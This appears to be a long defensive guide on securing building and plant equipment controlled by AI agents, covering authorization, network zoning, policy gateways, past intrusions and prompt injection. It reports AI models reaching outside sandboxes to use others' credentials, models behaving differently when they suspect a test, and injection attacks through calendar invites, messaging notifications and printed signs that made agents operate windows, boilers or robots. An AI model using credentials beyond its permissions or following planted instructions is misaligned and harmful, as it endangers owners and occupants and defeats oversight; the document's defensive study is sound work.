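Advance registration suits buildings and plants best, because a person has to add each agent. Identifying an agent by its developer's web address may identify only the product, rather than one customer's copy of it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also warns that this method can't by itself prevent another program on the user's machine from impersonating the client.

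The July revision also prohibits client software from reusing its registration credentials with a different authorization server. If an installer moves an agent from a test system to a live building with its own authorization server, the agent has to register again, which gives the owner a chance to review it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that this and the revision's other authorization changes apply long-established practices. An organisation can therefore often use its existing login system.

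### Short-lived tokens

The registered agent asks the authorization server for a token, naming the connector and the permissions it needs, such as reading temperatures and changing setpoints. The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't set a maximum. Fifteen minutes would be enough for an agent that adjusts rooms once an hour, since it can request a new token each time. The connector accepts requests from anyone who has the token, so an early expiry limits the damage a thief can do.

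Access can last much longer than fifteen minutes if the agent also has a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. A refresh token that is valid for six months gives the agent six months of access, unless someone cancels the token sooner. Authorization servers don't have to issue refresh tokens, so the owner can configure the server not to.

Permissions can also accumulate. Under the Model Context Protocol, client software that needs an extra permission should request it along with all those it requested before. If the heating agent once needed to edit a holiday schedule, it could keep that permission in later tokens. The owner can prevent this by having the agent return to its original list after each task. Client software acting on its own behalf may also abandon a request when it lacks the necessary permission, which is usually the better choice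 for equipment.

A valid token isn't enough by itself, because the connector also applies its own policy to the request, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP. The connector should do this for every request. ASD's ACSC warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an intruder can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

### Passing access to another agent

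If the heating agent asks a second agent to count the people on the third floor and shares its own token, the second agent also gets write access to 24 setpoints. The second agent should instead present its own identity to the authorization server and receive a token that covers only third-floor counts. That token should name both agents and expire no later than the first agent's token. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre advises withdrawing the extra access as soon as the subtask ends.

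MCP's authorization process doesn't narrow access in this way. OAuth, the set of standards MCP uses for authorization, has a separate method for exchanging one token for a narrower one, which an owner's authorization server may support. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a blog post by the network security vendor Tigera, lists agent identity and audit as further gaps that whoever runs the connector has to fill.

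Delegation is harder when one agent starts a second, which then calls a third. NIST treats this case as an open question, according to WorkOS, which sells login software. Owners of physical equipment can mostly avoid the problem if they let agents pass on read access only once and never let them pass on write access.

### Refusing unregistered agents

ASD's ACSC recommends denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The check needs to use the key rather than the agent's name, because attackers can publish agents and tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, and two unrelated Ignition connectors already share a name.

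Every route to the equipment needs the same check. For example, Agent DVR's local connector doesn't require a login by default, so an unregistered agent on the owner's network could use it. An owner can test the checks by running a copy of the heating agent with a new, unregistered key. The copy shouldn't be able to read any temperatures.

NIST has not finished its guidance on these steps. On 5 February 2026 it released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the paper proposes a demonstration with commercially available technology, which would lead to a practical guide. NIST (2026) asked organisations how they use agents and which standards they follow, and set a deadline of 2 April for comments.

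NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which says the demonstration is planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI". The page offers a summary of the responses and still invites comments. If a vendor claims its product complies with NIST's guidance on agent identity, the buyer should ask which document the vendor means.

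### Controllers with one password or none

Many older controllers can't recognise separate agents. Some have one password for everyone, and others accept commands without a password. The owner can still check each agent's identity by putting a policy gateway in front of the controller. The agent authenticates to the gateway with its own key, and only the gateway holds the controller's password. The gateway can also record which agent sent each command.

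The owner should replace the manufacturer's default password with a different one for each controller and, as with KNX devices, keep a copy. If someone who knows a password leaves, that is a reason to change it. Control rooms sometimes share a login deliberately so that an operator can act quickly in an emergency. Only the operators should use that login, since an agent doesn't have to remember a password under pressure.

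If a controller has no password, the gateway protects it only when the agent has no other network route to it. An owner who can't close the other routes should give the agent a copy of the plant's data and no connection to the controller.

Default passwords contributed to a series of intrusions in 2023. On 25 November, intruders took over a controller made by the Israeli company Unitronics at a pumping station belonging to the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The station maintained water pressure for two nearby townships. The intruders made the controller's screen display a message declaring Israeli-made equipment a target. An alarm alerted the staff, who took the system offline and switched to manual operation. CISA reported no known risk to the drinking water.

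CISA said the intruders probably exploited poor password security and the controller's exposure to the internet. US and Israeli agencies attributed the wider campaign to hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, who had compromised Unitronics devices that still used default passwords. The agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, including 34 at US water and wastewater facilities. Unitronics released software that requires users to change the default password, but owners had to install it.

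Anyone with the manual can know a default password, so its use doesn't show who is logging in. The password can also stay in place for years because it causes no visible problem. If an installer sets up an agent with the default, changing the password later will break the agent's connection, so staff have a reason to keep it.

Intruders may also have used a weak password to fully open a valve at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, on 7 April 2025. The valve released about 500 litres of water a second for around four hours before staff noticed, but the river could carry far more and nobody was hurt. The dam's owner suspected the password on a control panel that was accessible from the internet. In August, the head of Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers, which the Russian embassy disputed.

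None of these accounts involves an AI agent, but the Bremanger panel illustrates a risk of connecting one. If a panel has one password for both viewing and control, an owner who gives an agent that password to monitor the water level also gives it control of the valve. A separate level sensor would be safer. A stronger password would help keep strangers out but wouldn't limit what the agent could do.

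### Credentials within an agent's reach

An agent with its own identity may still find someone else's credentials. Local MCP connectors, for example, take credentials from their environment, where an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to read them. A heating agent that lacks permission to change a setpoint might find an administrator's password in a settings file and use that instead.

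Anthropic tests whether its models use credentials or files from outside their sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In November 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

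*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which agents get routine tasks that something outside the sandbox would help them complete. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. The 3.1% figure probably measures something narrower than reaching outside, such as misusing what the model found there.

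The higher figures also matter for passwords, because an agent that opens a file containing a password has exposed it, even if the agent never uses the password to log in. The password may now be in the agent's logs or on the servers of the company that runs the model.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% shows that two models can behave very differently when given the same opportunity, so an owner who changes models could raise or lower the risk without changing any permissions. Mythos 5.2 is available only to approved organisations, but the result is probably a reasonable guide to the behaviour of the generally available Fable 5.2 as well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

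Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so these percentages don't give the chance that a heating agent will misuse a password on a particular day. Most requests in a building would give an agent no reason to look for another credential. But even a low rate adds up over many tasks. If an agent had a 3.1% chance of using outside credentials in each of 100 similarly tempting tasks, and the tasks were independent, it would have about a 96% chance of doing so at least once. An attacker who steered the agent towards a password could make misuse more likely than in routine tasks.

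The model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in a separate audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found evidence in 43% of transcripts that such a suspicion had influenced one of the model's choices, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 3.1% could therefore understate what the model would do in a real building.

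O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. These measures included telling the model the sandbox's rules and giving it a way to report weaknesses. If a model reached outside in a third of cases, a 96% reduction would still leave about one case in 75.

Removing credentials from the agent's reach protects the owner whichever model the agent uses. To find them, an administrator can log in to the agent's machine with the agent's account and search for every password, key and token the account can open. The administrator should move credentials for other systems to the gateway or a separate store the agent can't read, then replace them in case the agent has already copied them.

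## Enforcing limits in the network and the equipment

Moving passwords to a gateway keeps them away from the agent, but the gateway also has to block bad commands, because the model might not always follow an instruction such as never to set a room above 24 °C. CISA explains that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input doesn't always produce the same output. An agent that refuses to set a room to 35 °C in 50 tests could still do it on the 51st attempt.

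A limit enforced outside the model blocks a bad command whatever its cause. For example, a temperature limit blocks a setting of 35 °C whether the model misread a message, an intruder stole the agent's token, or a manager meant to type 25. No single limit covers every route to the equipment, so engineers put several between the edge of the network and the machine.

### Zones, conduits and zero trust

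IEC 62443, the main family of international standards for securing industrial control systems, divides a site into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path for communication between zones. In the office building, the heating agent and its connector could be one zone, the building management server a second, the room controllers a third and the boiler's safety controls a fourth. The owner decides what may cross each conduit. The conduit between the agent and the server might carry 600 readings to the agent and changes to 24 setpoints to the server. No conduit would connect the agent to the boiler's safety controls.

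Zones don't have to follow the Purdue levels. A meeting room fan and a laboratory extractor may both have level 1 controllers, but they belong in different zones because a mistake with the extractor could injure someone. Under IEC 62443, safety equipment should have its own zone. If the owner can't separate it, everything in the same zone counts as safety-related.

Owners also give each zone a target security level, from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). A vendor's certificate can show that a controller is capable of level 2, but the zone may still be below that level if nobody turned on the controller's protections.

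Two government guides from 2026 apply similar ideas. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the first, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, with agencies from six other countries, and ASD's ACSC (2026) published it on 15 January. Its eight principles are goals, not minimum requirements. They include limiting how exposed each connection is, strengthening the boundary of the control network and planning how to isolate it.

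The second guide is CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State and published on 29 April 2026. Under zero trust, a system checks who is making a request and in what circumstances, even if the request comes from inside the network, because an intruder may already be there. For example, a room controller wouldn't accept the heating agent's command merely because the agent is on the building's network.

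Under one of the NCSC's principles, monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over operational technology. Much of what vendors now sell conflicts with this principle. An agent that runs on the business network and writes setpoints breaks it. The owner can come closer to following it by having the agent submit requests to a system inside the control network, which applies its own rules and sends the command. This is still a compromise, because the agent chooses the setpoint within the permitted range.

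### Sending data out

With most connectors, the agent connects to the building system whenever it needs a reading, so the building system has to accept incoming connections all the time. The NCSC recommends starting every connection from inside the control network. The building management server could send the 600 readings to an outside database every minute, and the agent would read that copy. An intruder who took over the agent could then see the readings but would have no open route to the server.

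An outbound connection can still bring commands in, just as a web browser connects out to a site and receives a page. For temperature changes in the office, the agent could leave each request in a queue outside the control network, and a program inside could collect new requests once a minute. This removes the need for an incoming connection, but the building's systems still have to check each request.

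Copying the readings requires a second database and software to fill it. It also adds a short delay, which doesn't matter for room temperatures but would for a fast chemical process. When the copying fails, the last readings may stay in the database and look normal. If it stops while a room is at 19 °C, the agent could keep raising the setpoint long after the room is warm. Each reading therefore needs a timestamp, and the connector should reject setpoint changes based on old readings.

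A one-way gateway goes further by removing the return path. The hardware version, often called a data diode, can physically send data in only one direction, so no configuration mistake can open a return path. The NCSC also describes a simpler version that relies on network rules and a protocol that needs no reply, but an administrator could accidentally undo those rules.

Neither version stops confidential data from leaving in the permitted direction or protects a network that has another connection, such as a contractor's modem. The NCSC also warns against installing two diodes in opposite directions to allow two-way exchange, with ordinary software on the protected side processing whatever comes in. A buyer who sees a data diode in a vendor's diagram should check for a second one pointing inwards.

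Apart from the price of the hardware, the main drawback of one-way gateways is that an agent outside can't change anything, so they suit sites where an agent only needs to read. A failure can also go unnoticed on the sending side, because the receiver can't report a missing message. Numbering the messages lets the receiver raise an alarm when one is missing.

### A buffer zone between the networks

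A buffer zone, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), is a separate network between the business and control networks. The NCSC recommends keeping a copy of the plant's historian, the database that stores process history, in the buffer zone so that business systems can query it without connecting to the control network. An outside company that needs to reach equipment connects to a broker in the buffer zone, and the broker checks and relays the connection.

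Routing connections through a broker prevents a compromised office computer, or the machine that hosts an agent, from connecting straight to a controller. It doesn't stop an intruder who has a valid login for the broker, or a harmful command that the broker is allowed to relay. The owner has to pay for more servers and update them often, because they are the most exposed part of the system. The NCSC prefers one well-maintained broker to a separate remote connection for each vendor, although a fault in a shared broker could cut off every vendor at once.

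A badly configured buffer zone can go unnoticed for years, because everything still works when a firewall rule allows too much traffic. Traffic that passes directly between a business address and a control address is a sign of this problem.

### The December 2025 attacks in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and two combined heat and power plants. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber incident teams, a single device at each farm's grid substation served as both the firewall and the gateway for remote access. Its login was open to the internet and didn't require a second proof of identity.

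Many of the farms had divided their networks into segments, but the intruders had administrator rights on the device that enforced the divisions, so they could reach every segment. Several kinds of equipment behind that device still had default passwords. The intruders damaged the controllers that linked the farms to the local grid operators. The operators lost remote contact with the farms, but the farms continued to generate electricity. CERT Polska found that the intruders had enough access to risk disrupting generation, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid.

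At the larger heat and power plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data. At the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, the intruders stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff quickly restored both, and customers didn't lose heat or electricity.

Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the intruders had reached the smaller plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the route from a wind farm through a private cellular network. The local grid company used this network to communicate with equipment at many sites, and had configured it so that any connected device could contact any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heat and power plant. It accepted administrator logins from the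 cellular network, still had its default password, and was connected to the plant's control systems.

The grid company had sensibly required its communication with each farm's controller to use a serial link and a single industrial protocol. The wind farm's cellular router met that requirement, but no rule covered the router's administration page, which was accessible from the farm's network. The same mistake is possible with a policy gateway. If the agent can reach the gateway's administration page, strict rules on the agent's commands may not protect the equipment.

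The plant's staff at first blamed contractors doing maintenance that day, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it already knew about the other attacks. A plant that has connected an agent could similarly blame the agent for changes an intruder made.

CERT Polska recommends blocking contact between devices on such private networks unless the devices need it, and allowing only listed connections to the control network. An organisation that can't check how another company has configured the network should trust that network no more than the internet. Surveys of companies that use these networks found the faulty configuration was common in Poland. *Poland energy sector cyber incident highlights OT and ICS security gaps* reports that the US agencies CISA and the Department of Energy told operators to change default passwords immediately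 and to require suppliers to do so in future.

### Policy gateways

The network layers control which systems can communicate, and a policy gateway checks the content of their requests. The NCSC recommends comparing messages at each boundary with a description of the permitted structure and values, and accepting only those that match. Some firewalls can also parse industrial protocols, which lets them allow read commands and block write commands.

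The office's gateway would accept only commands that set a room temperature. Each command would have to use the heating agent's key, name one of the 24 rooms, and give a value between 20 and 24 °C that is no more than 1 °C from the room's setpoint an hour earlier. The gateway would refuse everything else, so the owner would not have to predict every harmful command, as a list of banned commands would require.

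A gateway can't check whether a permitted command is sensible. It would let the agent heat an empty room to 24 °C in August if the agent raised the temperature gradually. The hourly limit also depends on the gateway storing a record of earlier changes. If a restart erases that record, the agent could raise the room's temperature by another degree too soon.

The gateway must decrypt any encrypted messages before it can check them. An intruder who took over the gateway could then read or alter everything passing through it. Engineers also have to update its rules whenever the building changes, which is probably the largest burden over time.

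Staff soon notice if the rules are too strict, because rooms stay cold and the log fills with refusals. Nobody complains when the rules are too loose, but an owner can check for this by occasionally sending a forbidden value to a spare test point and seeing whether the gateway refuses it. If the gateway fails, all the agent's commands should be blocked. The rooms would then stay at their last setpoints, which is acceptable in this office but might not be in a plant.

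### Limits inside the controller

The controller's own program can enforce a minimum, a maximum and a limit on the rate of change. These limits apply to commands from every source, including an operator's screen and an intruder who has got around the gateway. They also catch ordinary mistakes, such as a program sending a temperature of 72, meant as Fahrenheit, to a controller that works in Celsius.

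A controller can either reject a value outside its range or replace it with the nearest permitted one. Rejection is usually easier to notice. If the controller changes a requested setpoint of 35 to 24 without reporting it, the agent may continue as though the setpoint were 35. In either case, the connector should read the setpoint back after each change and report any difference from the requested value.

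CISA describes a related control that sets read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC, much as KODE OS does for points in a building. Writable setpoints still need an allowed range, because one with no maximum would accept 35 °C.

Anyone who can reprogram the controller, including an agent that loads control code, can remove all these limits. Adding the limits takes engineering time and may require a shutdown to load the new program. Some small room controllers have no function suitable for enforcing them.

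Limits can also disappear during repairs. Staff at the Polish heat and power plant reset the affected controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs, which shortened the outage. If a saved copy is older than the limits, reloading it removes them. After any repair or replacement, an engineer should compare the controller's limits with the approved ones.

### Safety systems and the Triton attack

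A safety system normally has its own sensors, controller, and valve or switch for stopping the process, so it can act even when the main controls show no problem. An agent should have no write access to it. If the agent needs readings from the safety system, it should get them through a one-way gateway, as the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends for data from safety systems.

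Some safety controllers also have a physical key switch. In the "run" position, the switch is meant to prevent anyone from changing the controller's program. To make a change, an engineer has to turn the switch to "program" by hand, which neither an agent nor a remote intruder can do. If the engineer forgets to turn it back, the program is unprotected.

In 2017, intruders attacked safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware now known as Triton. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh. The intruders had entered its office network by May through a poorly configured firewall. The buffer zone between the office and control networks was also poorly configured. From the control network, the intruders could reach the workstation engineers used to program the safety controllers.

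The key switch should still have stopped the attackers. Triton needed the switch to be in the "program" position, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's industrial security team. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* says the switch was allegedly in that position instead of "run".

On 2 June, one safety controller shut the refinery down. Engineers thought the cause was mechanical and restarted it a week later, so the intruders kept their access for another two months. On 4 August, six safety controllers shut the refinery down again, this time for ten days, losing it an estimated $938,000 in revenue. The FBI says bugs in the intruders' software triggered this shutdown, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. Nobody was hurt, but Triton could have given the intruders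 complete control of the safety system, including the power to stop it acting in an emergency. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

Idaho National Laboratory reports that the plant's operators received alarms showing that the safety controllers were in programming mode. They dismissed the alarms because their procedures only required them to acknowledge such alarms once a day. A similar routine could lead operators to treat an agent's refused commands as normal.

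In June 2018, Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, released a version that fixed the flaws, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use. ICS-CERT advised plants to keep safety controllers in locked cabinets, never to leave them in programming mode, and to connect their engineering workstations only to the safety network. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security added that staff should remove and secure the key, and the FBI recommended regular audits of the keys.

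In 2020, the industrial security company Dragos warned in *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* that intruders could exploit flaws in some safety controllers' network modules even with the key switch set to "run". Plants therefore need to isolate the safety network as well as keep the key in that position.

Safety systems are expensive because they duplicate equipment and sometimes stop a process unnecessarily. They also act only on dangerous conditions, so they won't prevent a cold office or a spoiled batch of product. Engineers have to test them regularly because some faults, such as a valve that has jammed open, don't shut the process down and may go unnoticed until an emergency.

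### Following one temperature command

Suppose a meeting room in the office has been at 21 °C for several hours. In one case, the heating agent requests 22 °C, which is within its limits. In another, it requests 35 °C. The table shows what happens to each request at each layer.

| Layer | Request for 22 °C | Request for 35 °C |
|---|---|---|
| **Data copy and request queue** | The agent reads 21 °C from the copy and leaves its request in the queue | The same, as the queue doesn't check the number |
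| **One-way gateway** | Would block the request, so the owner can't use one on this route | Would block the request |
| **Buffer zone** | Holds the queue and accepts the request because the agent is registered | Also accepts it, for the same reason |
| **Policy gateway** | Collects the request, finds it within the rules and passes it on | Refuses it and records the refusal |
| **Building management system** | Writes 22 °C to the controller | Receives nothing |
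| **Controller** | Accepts 22 °C and turns up the heating | Receives nothing, but would reject 35 °C if the gateway had let it through |
| **Boiler's safety cut-out** | Doesn't act | Doesn't act, and wouldn't even if the room got too hot |

Only the policy gateway and the controller check the temperature, so they shouldn't get their limits from the same file. If an engineer typed 42 instead of 24 in a shared file, neither maximum would stop the agent from setting 35 °C. The hourly limit would still block a sudden jump from 21 °C, but the agent could reach 35 °C one degree at a time. It is safer for one person to set the gateway's limits and another to set the controller's.

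If both checks failed, the room would warm towards 35 °C until someone noticed or the heating reached its full output. The boiler's cut-out detects only whether the boiler itself is overheating, and a boiler can make a room too warm while running normally. In a room that holds medicines, the owner should add a temperature alarm that doesn't depend on the building management system.

### The objection from old equipment

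Much of the equipment in buildings and plants is too old for some of these controls, and both guides acknowledge this. CISA says that applying office-style zero trust wholesale to operational technology is neither reasonable nor feasible. Controllers can stay in service for decades, and owners have few chances to update them. Even an ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline.

When a device lacks its own protection, the guides suggest adding it around the device. An owner can place an old controller on its own network segment, behind a newer gateway that inspects incoming traffic. Engineers can connect through a closely monitored computer that requires two proofs of identity, which the controller cannot check itself. CISA also suggests carrying old protocols inside an encrypted connection between gateways. Within the control network, it considers digital signatures generally safer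 than full encryption, because a signed message is still readable and need not be blocked when a certificate expires.

These substitutes protect the route to the device but leave the device itself as weak as before. An intruder who gets past them faces little resistance, as happened at the Polish wind farms when the operators lost control of their firewalls. The NCSC therefore treats network separation around obsolete equipment as temporary and tells owners to set a timetable for replacing the equipment. It also advises against relying on obsolete products to enforce security. A temperature limit in a controller that no longer gets updates is still worth having because it catches mistakes, but the owner also needs the same limit in a supported gateway.

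Some controls are missing because owners haven't turned them on, not because the equipment is too old to have them. CISA notes that owners often leave the secure versions of newer protocols off to make equipment easier to connect. At the Polish wind farms, some of the damaged controllers could check that new firmware came from the manufacturer, but nobody had turned the check on. The check might not have stopped the intruders, because it had a flaw that the manufacturer fixed in a later version. Even so, owners should find out which protections their equipment already has before they budget for replacements.

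An owner who can't do everything at once should decide where to begin, the NCSC suggests, by considering what each device does, whether it has a fail-safe, how long the work would take and whether attackers are currently targeting similar equipment. By those criteria, a laboratory extractor with no independent cut-out should come before 24 meeting rooms, even if the owner wants to use the agent in the meeting rooms first.

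## Keeping instructions hidden in data from reaching equipment

The gateway and controller limits check what a command would do, but not why the agent sent it. If a tenant's message misleads the heating agent into warming an empty floor to 24 °C, the command passes every check.

In prompt injection, an agent wrongly treats text in its data as instructions. In a building, that text could be in a tenant's message, a maintenance document, an alarm comment, a device name or a sign in front of a camera.

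### Why login and permission checks don't prevent it

During a prompt injection, the agent and its permissions are genuine. Only the reason for the request is wrong, and login and permission checks don't examine that reason.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to an old weakness in computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory and can run data as if it were a program. A language model similarly receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text.

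An agent can't ignore every instruction it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation has to change the agent's behaviour, or the agent couldn't learn to use the tool. They argue that whether an instruction is useful or harmful depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task. A web browser can usually identify which site supplied each piece of code, but agents have no reliable way to identify the source of text.

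An MCP connector's tool descriptions are also instructions from an outside source. An update to the connector could therefore change what an agent does without changing its permissions, so owners should review new descriptions as they would new software.

Developers can train models to resist planted instructions, but this only makes attacks less likely to succeed. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a model refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%.

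### Calendar invitations that operated a home

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested Google's Gemini assistant on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. When the user later asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar, it followed the instructions. It opened an apartment's windows and turned on the boiler and lights. In other tests it deleted a calendar event, leaked details of emails and started a video call that showed the user.

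The study covers 14 scenarios, but the researchers didn't carry out all of them. They rely on someone else's demonstration for disinformation, and they describe a self-spreading email attack only as something an attacker could build.

They rated each scenario with a method adapted from a car industry security standard. The impact score is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. The likelihood score depends on what the attacker needs, such as equipment, skill and time. They rated four scenarios critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. Opening the windows was rated critical, and operating the boiler or the lights was rated high. The paper says that 73% of the threats were high or above, but ten out of 14 is 71%.

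These ratings reflect how easy and harmful the researchers judged each attack to be, not how often it worked. They also apply to a private home. The windows received the top rating because someone could photograph the resident through them; the risk of burglary alone would have put them one grade lower. The boiler's rating doesn't apply to a plant, where switching on a boiler at the wrong time could do much more damage.

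Gemini already kept its calendar agent separate from the agent that controlled the home, and only a coordinating model could start either one. But the coordinating model read the calendar agent's output, so the planted text still reached the component that could open the windows.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In response, Google added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) also describes reminders to the model to keep to the user's task. Nassi and colleagues estimated, but did not test, that a somewhat different set of measures would reduce the risk to medium for the windows and to low for the boiler and lights.

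Yair, who works at the security company SafeBreach, then tested Google's changes. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Gemini refused the earlier kind of attack every time he tried it, but that he could again operate windows, a boiler and lights by attacking through notifications from messaging apps. Asking the user for confirmation didn't prevent this, because Gemini took the user's reply as consent to an action the user didn't know about.

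SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that an improved classifier blocked the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside research. Google says this type of attack isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from.

The confirmation was weak because it took place within the conversation, which the attacker's text could influence. A safer system would show a separate button labelled "Open the bedroom window", with the wording taken from the command itself. The user could still press it without thinking, especially after dozens of similar requests, but the label would show them the real action.

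### Signs that misled cameras

An agent that interprets camera images can also read any text in them. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot's workspace containing fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note on the table. They asked AI models which item the robot should pick up and where it should put it. They ran 5,670 trials, using 20 misleading notes and one harmless one, three layouts and three versions of the operator's command.

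The misleading notes worked in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Gemini's rate was higher when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule (41.2%) than when the operator gave a simple command (21.3%). These figures count bad plans rather than accidents, because the robot's arm never moved.

Signs can be far more effective if an attacker prepares them carefully. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used software to optimise signs for particular tasks. In simulations, the signs misled an agent tracking objects from the air in up to 95.5% of attempts, a driving agent in up to 81.8% and an agent landing a drone in up to 72.8%. On a real robotic vehicle, the rate reached at least 87%. The tasks differ from those in the sorting study, but the results suggest that a model's resistance to a few simple printed notes is weak evidence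 that it would resist a determined attacker.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old models by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, found that stronger reasoning didn't necessarily make models more resistant to text in an image. An owner shouldn't assume, without testing, that a more capable model has solved the problem.

Some products combine AI analysis of camera images with control of equipment, although neither the sorting study nor the vehicle study involved a security camera in a building. Rhombus's connector, for example, can query an AI model about a camera's picture and can also unlock doors. If one agent does both at an entrance, anyone standing outside can show text to the agent that controls the lock.

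Samarakoon and colleagues also tested three defences. Warning the model to ignore text in the scene stopped 75% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and a second verification stage stopped 85% to 100%. Hiding all text before the model saw the image stopped every attack. Hiding text would suit an agent that counts people in a lobby, but not one that reads number plates or delivery labels.

### Filters, reminders and separate agents

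A defence can easily stop attacks if it also stops the agent from working, so a useful comparison has to measure both attack success and task completion. Zhang and colleagues tested five defences with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work, none of which involved controlling a building.

The simplest defences in their comparison remind the model what the user wants, either by putting markers around the user's request or by repeating it after each step. A third asks the model to choose the tools it needs before it starts, then removes the rest. A fourth uses a separate classifier to look for planted instructions and stops the agent if it finds any.

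The fifth, Zhang and colleagues' own AgentSandbox, uses a permanent agent to keep the user's personal information and a temporary one to deal with outside services. The system gives the temporary agent only the information its task needs, then deletes that agent when the task is done. It also applies fixed rules to check what passes between the temporary agent and the outside world.

The table includes two more systems, IsolateGPT and SEAgent, from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In each cell, the first figure is for an undefended agent and the second is for a defended one. The figures from Zhang and colleagues are averages across the four groups of tasks. Their text gives the undefended attack rate as 59%, but the table uses 44%, the average of their detailed results.

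| Defence | Tested by | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate work done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Markers around the request** | Zhang and colleagues | 44% → 28% | 84% → 76% |
| **Repeating the request** | Zhang and colleagues | 44% → 27% | 84% → 86% |
| **Model chooses its tools first** | Zhang and colleagues | 44% → 9% | 84% → 71% |
| **Classifier that stops the agent** | Zhang and colleagues | 44% → 7% | 84% → 37% |
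| **AgentSandbox** | Zhang and colleagues | 44% → 4% | 84% → 82% |
| **IsolateGPT (separate agents)** | Ji and colleagues | 39% → 0.8% | 63–79% → 37–54% |
| **SEAgent (mandatory rules)** | Ji and colleagues | 39% → 0% | 63–79% → 68–75% |

The two groups of results aren't directly comparable. Both studies measured attacks on AgentDojo, but Ji and colleagues measured legitimate work by counting correct tool calls on a different set of tasks. Their ranges cover tasks that need one, two, or three or more tools.

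The classifier has the worst trade-off. It stopped most attacks but also blocked more than half of the work the undefended agent could do. A facilities manager would probably soon turn it off. Google's classifier, however, can remove a suspicious email and let the rest of the task continue.

Separation worked much better in AgentSandbox than in IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own isolated model and uses another model to plan the work. IsolateGPT blocked nearly all instructions planted in tool results. But when Ji and colleagues put the instructions in a reference database that the planning model read, 43% to 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm. As with Gemini, the separation failed because outside text reached the model in charge.

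### Mandatory rules based on where information came from

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, records which tools, databases and other agents have supplied information during a task and applies fixed rules to the agent's next action, rather than trying to detect malicious text. The agent can't change or waive these mandatory access rules.

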